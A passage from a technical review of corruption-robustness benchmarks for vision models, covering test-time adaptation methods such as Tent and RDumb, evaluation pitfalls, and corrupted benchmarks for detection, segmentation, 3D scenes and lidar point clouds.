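The methods described so far produce a fixed network, which then classifies each corrupted image separately. In 2020, researchers began to adjust the network during the test as well, using the corrupted images without their labels. This test-time adaptation can lower the error on ImageNet-C about as much as the best training methods. But an adapted network has already processed many images with the same corruption, so its score isn't comparable with a fixed network's.

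Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argued in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that many real systems see the same corruption across successive images, so they can adapt to it. For example, dirt on a factory camera stays there from one picture to the next, and a car can be in a sandstorm for a while. The researchers accepted that this isn't true of every application, and proposed publishing scores after adaptation alongside the usual ones.

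### Replacing the stored averages

Their method changes only the batch normalisation layers. For a value *z* in a feature map, such a layer computes

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature map, and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β in training. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. During testing, the network normally uses averages stored from the training images.

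Corruptions make those stored averages wrong. Suppose a feature map has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1, but on foggy images the actual figures are 1 and 0.5. A value of 1.5 is one standard deviation above the mean for foggy images, but the layer uses the stored averages, places it half a standard deviation below the mean, and passes this error on to every later layer.

Schneider and colleagues replaced the stored averages with averages from the corrupted test images, or blended the two:

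$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma_s^2+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma_t^2.$$

The subscript *s* marks the stored values, and *t* marks the values from *n* test images. *N* is the number of images the stored values count for. With *N* = 16 and *n* = 8, the stored values get two thirds of the weight, so the mean in the example becomes 1.67. Setting *N* to zero ignores the stored values, which works well only if there are enough test images.

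The table gives mCE in per cent. The last column uses all 50,000 images of each corruption type and severity for the standard network, and batches of 4,096 for the others.

| ResNet-50 trained with | No adaptation | 8 images | Large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| SIN and photographs | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
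| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 52.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Adapting to even a single image lowered the standard network's mCE to 71.4%, and most of the improvement came within the first 32 images. Adaptation left the network's filters unchanged, which fits Mummadi and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks already have features that are robust to corruption. Adaptation can also change how training methods rank. Adversarial noise training beats AugMix by 1.9 points without adaptation but trails it by 2.6 points with adaptation.

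The gain depends on every batch containing one corruption type at one severity. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the types and severities together, adaptation lowered the standard network's average error by only 0.2 points, from 61.1% to 60.9%, compared with 11.5 points on the unshuffled images. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which rescales each image separately, had an error of 57.3% on the shuffled images without adaptation.

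### Tent: making the network more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also took the averages from the test images, but went on to adjust γ and β. They had no labels to learn from, so they minimised the entropy of the network's predictions,

$$H=-\sum_k p(k)\ln p(k),$$

where *p*(*k*) is the probability that the network gives to class *k*. Entropy is high when the network is unsure. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions are more often right, and because stronger corruption tends to raise entropy.

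For each batch of 64 images, Tent makes its predictions and then changes γ and β slightly to lower the entropy of those predictions, so each change affects only later batches. γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, which limits how far the network can drift from its original training.

A network can be confident and wrong. If it gave every image the same label with certainty, the entropy would be zero. Even without such a failure, adaptation makes the network's confidence less reliable. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* reports that adapting with Tent to Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C tripled the calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

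On ImageNet-C, Tent lowered a ResNet-50's average error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from recomputing the normalization statistics alone. Wang and colleagues found no improvement on ImageNetV2, which has no added corruptions.

### What an adapted score measures

Wang and colleagues compared Tent's 44.0% error with 50.2% for adversarial noise training and 51.7% for AugMix, and called Tent the new state of the art. But those two networks classified each image alone, while Tent adapted to a stream of up to 50,000 images with the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues gave the two trained networks new averages from the test images, their errors fell to 42.0% and 40.2%, below Tent's. Schneider and colleagues used larger batches than Tent did, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that Tent's lead came mainly from access to the test images.

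A network that adapts at test time learns from whatever corruption it is tested on, so no corruption type can be held out in the usual sense. Researchers can still choose settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the network, without using the test types. They can also check whether a method depends on the benchmark's long runs of one corruption and its lack of a time limit.

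### The severity-5 protocol

Later papers on adaptation usually test only severity 5, where an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 18% of images correctly, compared with 39% across all five severities. These results can't be converted into an mCE. They also leave out the milder corruptions, where adaptation has less room to improve accuracy and could reduce it without anyone noticing.

In one version of the protocol, the program restores the original network before each new corruption type. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) used this version in *Tempora* to compare nine methods on a ResNet-50. Average accuracy was 31.7% with new averages alone, 42.9% with Tent and 49.1% with the best method, CMF. On defocus blur, however, new averages lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 15.1%. Restoring the network restarts every method whenever the corruption changes, which would not happen with a camera outdoors.

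In the other version, the network adapts to all fifteen corruption types in a row, 750,000 images in total, without being reset. This test is harder because mistakes can build up, but it proved too short to reveal some failures.

### Streams on which the methods collapse

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a longer test called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, and one fades out as the other grows stronger. Motion blur might slowly give way to Gaussian noise, which then gives way to a third type.

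They divided the severity scale into steps of 0.25 and measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on every combination, using 463 million corrupted images. They then used these measurements to choose paths of nearly constant difficulty, with accuracy of about 34%, 17% or 2%. The stream stays at each step for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, and a full run contains 7.5 million images.

They say a method has collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network. The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracies in per cent.

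| Method | ImageNet-C types in a row | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New averages only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA lowers entropy as Tent does, but skips images on which the network is unsure or whose predictions resemble earlier ones. It was among the best methods on the shorter sequence but failed almost completely on the medium and hard streams. EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original parameters, which prevented collapse here. But with a vision transformer, EATA reached only 38.5% accuracy on the medium stream, below the unadapted network's 42.0%. Using new averages alone can't fail gradually in this way, because the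 network computes them from the current batch only.

Press and colleagues proposed a remedy called RDumb, which runs ETA and restores the original network after every 1,000 batches. Restarting does little harm because ETA needs only about 200 batches, or 12,500 images, to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption. The team chose the interval using the benchmark's four tuning corruption types. Accuracy on these was 46.7% with 1,000 batches and 46.4% with 2,000, so the exact value matters little.

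### Teachers that change and teachers that don't

In 2026, collapse was still a problem for methods in which a "student" network learns from a "teacher", such as CoTTA. Both start as copies of the original network. The student learns from each batch with the teacher's help, and the teacher's parameters θᵗ then move slightly towards the student's parameters θˢ:

$$\theta^t_n=\beta\,\theta^t_{n-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta^s_n.$$

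Here β is usually 0.999. This slow averaging is meant to keep the teacher stable, but the weight of the original parameters after *n* batches is βⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 batches and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, and their errors carry over to the next student.

In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher fixed by setting β to 1. They tested four methods on CCC and on the severity-5 sequence repeated 20 times. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

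| Method | Repeated ImageNet-C, usual teacher | Repeated ImageNet-C, fixed teacher | CCC, usual teacher | CCC, fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 18.8 | 40.4 | 2.4 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA | 52.8 | 35.4 | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| RoTTA | 13.2 | 32.9 | 1.1 | 21.7 |
| PETAL | 36.8 | 32.3 | 13.1 | 16.3 |

On CCC, the unadapted network scored 16.8%. All four usual versions scored lower, and a fixed teacher raised three of them above 16.8%. But new averages alone reached 27.3% and RDumb reached 37.0%, so on this stream the fixed teacher mostly prevented damage from adaptation.

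CoTTA lost 17 points on the repeated sequence when its teacher was fixed, although its usual version had been the best method there. Sójka and colleagues attributed this to the fixed teacher holding the student too close to the original network. They also found that CoTTA with β = 0.9999 did better than a fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100. Choosing β would therefore require knowing how long the system will run.

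### Settings chosen with the answers

A researcher who tries several learning rates and keeps the one with the highest ImageNet-C accuracy has used the test labels, even though the adaptation itself uses none. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, found that most papers listed their final settings without explaining how they had chosen them. To measure the effect of this choice, they ran each method with a range of settings and compared different rules for picking one. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with batches of ten images. The unadapted network scores 18.0%.

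| Rule for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy with all test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Best accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| Best accuracy on clean images after adaptation | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Best accuracy on CIFAR-100-C | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| Lowest entropy on the test images | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 | 22.6 |

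EATA beats Tent by almost five points when the settings are chosen using the test labels, but loses by more than 16 when they are chosen using CIFAR-100-C. Choosing the settings that give the lowest entropy produces very poor results for both methods, because they already minimise entropy and the rule therefore favours runs in which that minimisation went wrong.

AdaContrast and MEMO depend less on the settings in most rows, but they have a different advantage because some of the changes they make to test images while adapting are also used to make ImageNet-C, as Cygert and colleagues point out. AdaContrast, for instance, blurs images and changes their colours.

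They recommend that papers state the selection rule, and that researchers label a small number of test images where possible. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, had already followed a stricter rule by choosing all their settings on the benchmark's four tuning types. Their method treats the network's own top prediction as the correct label *i* and minimises

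$$\frac{1-p(i)^q}{q},$$

with *q* between 0 and 1. This loss reacts less strongly to wrong labels than the usual one. The method lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 50.5%. It also lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images from 51.7% to 40.9%, although new averages alone had hardly helped that network. Choosing settings this way avoids tuning on the test types themselves, though not on similar ones.

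### Time limits

Standard tests also wait for each method to finish before supplying the next batch. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) supplied images at a constant rate, and Tent's error rose at every learning rate tried. Sreeram and colleagues ran a similar test in which batches arrived about as fast as an unadapted network could process them, and counted every missed batch as wrong. CMF, the most accurate method without a time limit, processed a quarter of the batches and reached 11.5% accuracy, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted network and 30.8% for a method that only computes new averages. Across 240 tests with various time limits, CMF came first in 29.

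### Mixed and unfamiliar corruptions

There is less evidence on how current methods handle images with different corruptions in random order. CCC doesn't test this, because at least 1,000 images in a row share the same pair of corruptions at the same strengths. The order of the images doesn't affect MEMO, which adapts to each image separately. It makes altered copies of the image, adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its average prediction across them, and then restores the original network. This is much closer to the original one-image test, but MEMO is about ten times slower than the other methods and gains only about seven points at severity 5.

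Press and colleagues also tested the methods on unfamiliar corruption types, running them on the 12 corruptions of ImageNet-3DCC one after another. RDumb raised accuracy from 31.5% without adaptation to 45.2%, a gain of 13.7 points, compared with 28.5 points on the ImageNet-C sequence. The new corruptions left less room for improvement, but RDumb also closed a smaller share of the gap to the network's accuracy on clean images, about 31% compared with 49% on ImageNet-C. Tent reached only 24.4%, which was worse than no adaptation.

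## Detection, segmentation and 3D scenes, 2019 to 2026

ImageNet-C tests programs that give a whole photograph one label. A self-driving car also has to know where each object is, how far away it is and where the road ends. From 2019 on, researchers applied the ImageNet-C method to such tasks, first by copying its corruption types and later by designing new ones for depth and for laser scanners. There are many photographs of streets in real bad weather, so it was easier for these researchers than for ImageNet researchers to check whether gains on synthetic corruptions held in real conditions.

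### Boxes around objects

An object detector draws a rectangular box around each object it finds, names the object and states a confidence. A scoring program compares each box with one that a person drew, using the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area covered by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by at least one box}}.$$

A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU is above a threshold. A detector that also reports less certain detections misses fewer objects but raises more false alarms. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the share of reported boxes that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall (the share of objects found). PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, uses an IoU threshold of 50%. The larger COCO collection and the street scenes of Cityscapes average AP over thresholds from 50% to 95%, so a loosely placed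 box gets only partial credit.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied ImageNet-C's fifteen corruption types at five severities to the test images of all three collections. They called the results PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. Their rules for training and tuning are much the same as those of ImageNet-C. Their main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and they divide it by the clean score to get the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

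$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},\qquad \text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}},$$

where *P* is the AP. Unlike mCE, this score doesn't divide by AlexNet's errors, so a point of AP counts equally for every corruption type.

They tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone, which turns the image into features. On Cityscapes its AP fell from 36.4 on clean images to 12.2 on corrupted ones, so it kept about a third of its performance. It kept 50% on COCO and 60% on PASCAL VOC.

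The largest backbone tested raised the detector's AP on COCO from 36.3 to 41.3 on clean images and from 18.2 to 23.4 on corrupted ones. The ratio of corrupted to clean AP improved from 50% to 57%, but both versions lost about 18 points to corruption. Whether the larger network is more robust therefore depends on the measure, as it did for AlexNet and ResNet-50. Improving the later part of the detector, which places and labels the boxes, helped less. Cascade R-CNN gained 4.1 points over Faster R-CNN on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that this part can't recover information the backbone has already lost.

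### Repainted street scenes and real weather

The same researchers also repainted the training images, as for Stylized-ImageNet. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP.

| Training images | PASCAL VOC, clean | PASCAL-C | COCO, clean | COCO-C | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 80.5 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| Repainted images | 68.0 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
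| Both together | 80.4 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 |

Training on both original and repainted images raised the score on all three corrupted sets and noticeably lowered the clean score only on COCO. Training on repainted images alone raised the rPC on COCO from 50% to 66% even though the detector got worse on both corrupted and clean images, so the ratio can mislead.

Michaelis and colleagues then tested whether the gain held outside their fifteen corruption types. They used BDD100k, a set of driving videos with frames labeled by weather and time of day, to train detectors on clear-weather or daytime frames and test them in other conditions. They also used Foggy Cityscapes, which consists of Cityscapes photographs with realistic computer-generated fog. The last column shows how much of the standard detector's performance loss the repainted images recovered.

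| Test images | Photographs only | Both together | Gain | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | 0.4 | – |
| Real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Light artificial fog | 30.2 | 32.2 | 2.0 | 32% |
| Medium artificial fog | 25.1 | 29.9 | 4.8 | 42% |
| Dense artificial fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 42% |
| Cityscapes-C | 12.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 | 21% |

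(Rain has no share because it cost the standard detector only 0.2 points. Many frames marked as rainy just show wet roads.)

Michaelis and colleagues concluded that performance on synthetic corruptions is connected to performance on natural ones. Every gain is positive, which supports their conclusion. But the large gains are all on synthetic fog, and the gain on real photographs never exceeds one point. This is weak evidence for their stronger claim that the benchmark predicts performance in real bad weather.

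### Newer detectors and small objects

Detectors have improved a great deal on clean images since 2019, but corruption still lowers their accuracy by about as much. In tests by Yang and colleagues, AP fell by about 20 points for both Faster R-CNN (from 37.6 on COCO to 17.5 on COCO-C) and the later YOLOv8s (from 46.1 to 25.5). Their method, which replaces the fragile filters at the start of a network, raised AP on COCO-C by 0.5 to 0.7 points for five older detectors and by 1.5 to 2.2 points for two YOLO models.

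*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found the same steady decline with severity in YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and a transformer-based detector. ImageNet-C-style corruptions generally reduced performance more than distortions from image-quality research, which imitate the flaws people notice in ordinary pictures. COCO-C scores may therefore underestimate how well detectors work on everyday photographs.

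Vision-language detectors, which find whatever objects a written prompt names, have the same weakness. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that the AP of one such detector, YOLO-World, approaches zero on the three noise types and pixelation at high severity. The paper's method, which adapts the detector to the test images, raised the AP on every corruption type at every severity. As with classifiers, an adapted detector's score isn't comparable with a fixed detector's.

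The size and number of objects explain part of the damage. According to *Robust Onion* (2026), vision-language detectors cope much better with objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than with objects of at most 32 by 32, and they are very robust when an image contains only one object. They kept about 60% of their performance on the ODinW-13 collection, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. About half of the ODinW-13 images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO. Object size may also help explain Faster R-CNN's poor ratio on Cityscapes, where many objects are small and far away.

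Blur and noise are especially harmful where an object is already hard to see. *COD10K-C* (2026) applies eight corruption types to 2,026 photographs of camouflaged objects, such as insects on bark. The networks tested were much more sensitive to blur and noise than to changes in brightness or colour. Dodge and Karam had found the same ranking for classifiers ten years earlier.

### Corruptions that move the objects

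A corruption that shifts an object slightly leaves its class label correct but may make its bounding box or outline wrong. Of the fifteen types, the elastic transformation is the clearest problem because it warps the image. Zoom blur also spreads objects outwards, and frosted glass blur displaces pixels slightly.

Suppose a warp moves an object four pixels to the right, but the benchmark still uses the old box. If the detector places its box perfectly around the new position, the IoU for an object 200 pixels wide is 196/204, or 96%, and the detection counts as correct at all ten COCO thresholds (50% to 95% in steps of 5%). For an object 20 pixels wide, the IoU is 16/24, or 67%, and the detection counts at only four. The detector would lose points because the labels are wrong, mostly on small objects, where its score is already lowest.

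When a corruption moves parts of an image, the labels can be moved in the same way so that they still match. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) did this for the bulging distortion of a camera lens, applying it to both the photograph and its labels. They left out the elastic transformation and zoom blur, the two corruptions that cause the worst mismatches.

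### A label for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assigned to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them did. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes.

Kamann and Rother tested networks on sixteen of ImageNet-C's nineteen corruption types and three new ones. The new ones were a lens distortion, a noise that is stronger in dark areas, as in a real camera, and a blur that grows towards the edges of the picture, as with a real lens. All the networks had trained on clean images. Most of them lost only about two points of mIoU on the lens blur, but DeepLabv3+, the paper's main network, lost 18 on ImageNet-C's defocus blur. The two blurs may differ in strength, but someone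 who cares about ordinary lens flaws would still learn little from the defocus score.

They also removed or replaced one part of DeepLabv3+ at a time and retrained it, more than a hundred trainings in all. This shows the effect of each part better than a comparison of unrelated networks would. The parts were:

- **Atrous convolutions** are filters with gaps between their weights, so that they cover a wider area.
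- **Atrous spatial pyramid pooling** combines several such filters with different gaps, to capture objects of different sizes.
- **The dense prediction cell** is a replacement for this pooling that came out of an automated search for the highest score on clean images.
- **The long-range link** passes early, detailed features directly to a late stage of the network.
- **Global average pooling** adds a summary of the whole image.

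The table gives the mIoU in per cent on Cityscapes with the largest backbone. The noise column averages only the three mildest severities because mIoU is close to zero under stronger noise.

| Version | Clean | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 78.6 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 40.2 |
| Without atrous convolutions in the backbone | 77.9 | 57.9 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 40.7 |
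| Without pyramid pooling | 73.9 | 59.5 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Dense prediction cell instead of pyramid pooling | 78.8 | 59.4 | 7.3 | 14.4 | 32.0 |
| Without the long-range link | 77.9 | 63.2 | 13.9 | 16.9 | 36.1 |
| With global average pooling | 78.6 | 61.7 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 40.6 |

Atrous convolutions helped against blur and noise. Blur makes neighbouring pixels nearly identical, so a filter that skips the immediate neighbours may collect more information. The dense prediction cell had the best clean score but halved the score on Gaussian noise and lowered it by eight points on JPEG compression. Kamann and Rother suspected that the automated search had overfitted to clean images, whereas the usual worry about ImageNet-C is overfitting to its corruption types.

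Few of these effects held on other image collections. On PASCAL VOC, atrous convolutions did not help against blur, perhaps because its photographs contain few small, distant objects. Global average pooling improved robustness with every backbone there, but on Cityscapes it made the largest backbone more vulnerable to noise. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, hardly any design choice affected robustness. The dense prediction cell reduced robustness on all three collections, though only slightly on ADE20K. Kamann and Rother present their findings as design rules, but on this evidence only the warning about the dense prediction cell generalizes.

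Yang and colleagues recently tested segmentation networks with and without their method on Cityscapes-C and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The figures are changes in mIoU, in points.

| Network | Change on Cityscapes-C | Change on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | −0.3 |
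| DANet | +4.0 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 |
| **Average** | **+4.1** | **+0.9** |

About a fifth of the gain on Cityscapes-C carries over to the real weather in ACDC. Most of that fifth comes from GCNet, which had the lowest starting score on ACDC. Mask2Former improved the most on Cityscapes-C but got slightly worse on ACDC. The method didn't lower any network's score in real fog, but it lowered one network's score by five points in rain. The paper describes these results as improvements "across most backbones", which is true of four out of six, but this description leaves out how large the improvements were.

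### Focus, fog and motion that depend on distance

Most ImageNet-C corruptions ignore how far objects are from the camera. The benchmark's defocus blur applies the same disk to every pixel, while a real lens focused on a nearby cup blurs the wall behind it. Real fog hides distant houses before it hides the nearest car, and a moving camera smears nearby objects more than distant ones. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) used each pixel's distance from the camera to make corruptions vary with depth.

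For fog, they used a standard formula from optics:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

*R* is the clean image and *A* is the brightness of the fog. The share *t* of light that reaches the camera shrinks as the distance *d* grows, and β sets the thickness of the fog. For example, suppose a dark car has a brightness of 0.2, the fog has a brightness of 0.9, and β = 0.02 per metre. At 10 metres, 82% of the car's light gets through, and the car appears in the photograph with a brightness of 0.33. At 100 metres, only 14% gets through and the brightness rises to 0.81, so the car almost disappears.

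To imitate focus, the program does the following.

1. It cuts the scene into layers by distance.
2. It picks one layer to keep sharp.
3. It calculates from a simple camera model how strongly to blur each of the others.
4. It blends the layers back together.

For motion blur, it turns the photograph into a cloud of coloured points in space, moves an imaginary camera along a short path through the cloud, and draws the view from each position. A second program fills the gaps that appear behind nearby objects. Averaging the views blurs near objects more than far ones.

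The full set has twenty corruption types. Some need a complete 3D model of the scene, such as casting shadows or moving the camera so that a plant hides a fridge. Others, such as sensor noise in low light, don't depend on depth. Kar and colleagues matched the severities to those of the 2D corruptions using a measure of how similar a corrupted image looks to the original, which makes the two sets easier to compare.

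ImageNet photographs come without distances, so the program estimates them with another neural network, MiDaS. Kar and colleagues checked the effect of using estimates on indoor scenes with known distances. A test network's errors on images made with estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images made with true distances. They also compared their focus effect with that of Adobe After Effects, a professional video program, and found a correlation of 0.80 between the resulting errors. Flat defocus blur matched the professional effect less well. Neither check used photographs with real focus blur, so it is plausible that the corruptions are realistic, but this was not shown directly.

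### Did methods tuned on flat corruptions hold up?

ImageNet-3DCC, the version for classifiers, has twelve corruption types. Kar and colleagues found that methods ranked in broadly the same order on it as on ImageNet-C, but some gaps between methods were smaller. Adversarial noise training had a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C and about the same on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix helped much less on ImageNet-3DCC than on ImageNet-C.

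Yang and colleagues report mCEs for the same networks on three sets of corruptions. The table shows how much each training method lowered the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50, in points. Mixup blends pairs of photographs and their labels, and TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each image. The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better training settings.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
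|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 3.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Mixup | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 6.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Modern recipe | 10.2 | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| Suppress and Diversify | 4.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Mixup appears to generalise far better than TrivialAugment when tested only on ImageNet-C-bar, but the opposite appears true on ImageNet-3DCC alone. The modern recipe gained at least as much on both of these newer sets as on ImageNet-C, making it the only method here whose gain looks independent of the corruption list.

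These shares also vary between laboratories. AugMix kept about three quarters of its gain on ImageNet-3DCC in these results, but only a sixth in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*.

Kar and colleagues also tested training on the corruptions, using the task of predicting which way each visible surface faces. They started from a network trained on a large, varied collection of scenes, trained it further with ImageNet-C's 2D corruptions, and then added the new effects for focus, motion and lighting. The figures are average errors multiplied by 100.

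| Test images | Original network | With flat corruptions | With flat and 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat corruptions | 6.43 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| 3D corruptions | 6.13 | 5.94 | 5.42 |
| Focus effect from After Effects | 7.84 | 6.50 | 4.94 |

Training on flat corruptions lowered the error on flat corruptions by 10% and on 3D corruptions by only 3%. Adding the 3D effects lowered the error everywhere, even on flat corruptions. The largest gain was on the After Effects images, but these do not test an unfamiliar corruption, because the training included changes of focus. The final network did slightly worse than the original on a separate set of ordinary photographs.

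Kar and colleagues argued that the new corruptions add diversity, because a test network's errors on them were less correlated. The average correlation was 0.32 between pairs of 2D corruptions, 0.28 between pairs of 3D ones and 0.30 between a 2D and a 3D one. These differences are small, so by this measure a 3D corruption resembles a 2D one about as much as two 2D ones resemble each other. The better argument for the 3D set is that its fog and focus effects look more realistic.

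### Objects made of points

Many self-driving cars carry a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to measure distance. Each echo gives one point with three coordinates and a brightness, and a full scan gives a point cloud. Corruptions of a point cloud remove, add or move points, since it has no pixels to blur or brighten.

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built ModelNet40-C for single objects. They applied fifteen corruption types, in three groups of five, to the test objects in ModelNet40, a set of 12,308 point clouds made from computer models of 40 kinds of object. Density corruptions hide, thin out or thicken parts of an object; noise corruptions shift points or add stray ones; and transformations rotate or bend the whole object.

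Six networks had an average error of 7% on clean objects and 26% on corrupted ones. The error was 72% under the lidar corruption, which keeps only the side of the object a scanner would see, and 27% even under rotations of 15 degrees or less.

The next table gives errors in per cent for several training methods, averaged over the six networks. The methods in the last three rows adapt the network to the test objects.

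| Method | Density | Noise | Transformations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 33.7 | 26.2 | 18.4 | 26.1 |
| PointCutMix-R | 28.5 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| PointMixup | 30.6 | 18.2 | 14.1 | 21.0 |
| RSMix | 26.8 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 20.5 |
| New normalisation averages | 27.7 | 18.4 | 15.4 | 20.5 |
| Tent | 27.3 | 17.3 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| PointCutMix-R and Tent | 23.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 15.4 |

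Each augmentation did best on the corruptions it resembles. PointCutMix-R, which had the lowest error on noise, merges random points from two objects, so that each object looks like scattered noise around the other. PointMixup did best on transformations, which bend an object much as PointMixup gradually morphs one object into another. RSMix did best on density corruptions, and it joins separate pieces of two objects, which leaves parts missing. Mintun and colleagues had found the same pattern for images. The specialisation is only partial, because every augmentation also lowered the error in the other two groups.

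One corruption type has a large effect on how the networks rank. PointNet, the oldest design, has the highest average error (28.3%), mostly because it misclassifies 94% of objects when stray points surround them. Its average error over the other fourteen types is 23.6%, the second lowest of the six networks. PointNet++ misclassifies only 19% of the objects surrounded by stray points because it groups points within a fixed radius, which excludes distant ones.

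Sun and colleagues forbid training on ModelNet40-C itself but allow training on similar corruptions if researchers disclose it. The rules are stricter for ModelNet-C, a different benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022). The paper breaks corruptions down into seven basic operations, such as jittering, dropping or adding points, and bans similar operations from training. Because the operations are so basic, the ban is broad. PointCutMix-R, for example, both drops and adds points.

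### Lidar on the road

In driving scenes, a network has to find cars and people among the lidar points or label every point. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines 27 corruption types for lidar and cameras, each with five severities. They cover weather, sensor faults, motion, odd or deformed objects, and poor alignment between lidar and camera. Applying them to three driving datasets produced KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C.

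Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors. Motion corruptions did the most damage, for example when errors in the car's estimate of its own movement misalign the points within a scan. Here too, the labels can contribute to the measured damage. If a corruption shifts an object's points but the correct box stays where it was, a detector that follows the points scores lower. Detectors that combine lidar and camera were the most robust, and camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable. Existing augmentation methods helped little.

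They also discussed whether artificial weather is realistic enough, and reported that detectors behave consistently on it and on data from real bad weather. This is evidence only for the four weather types, not for the other 23 corruption types.

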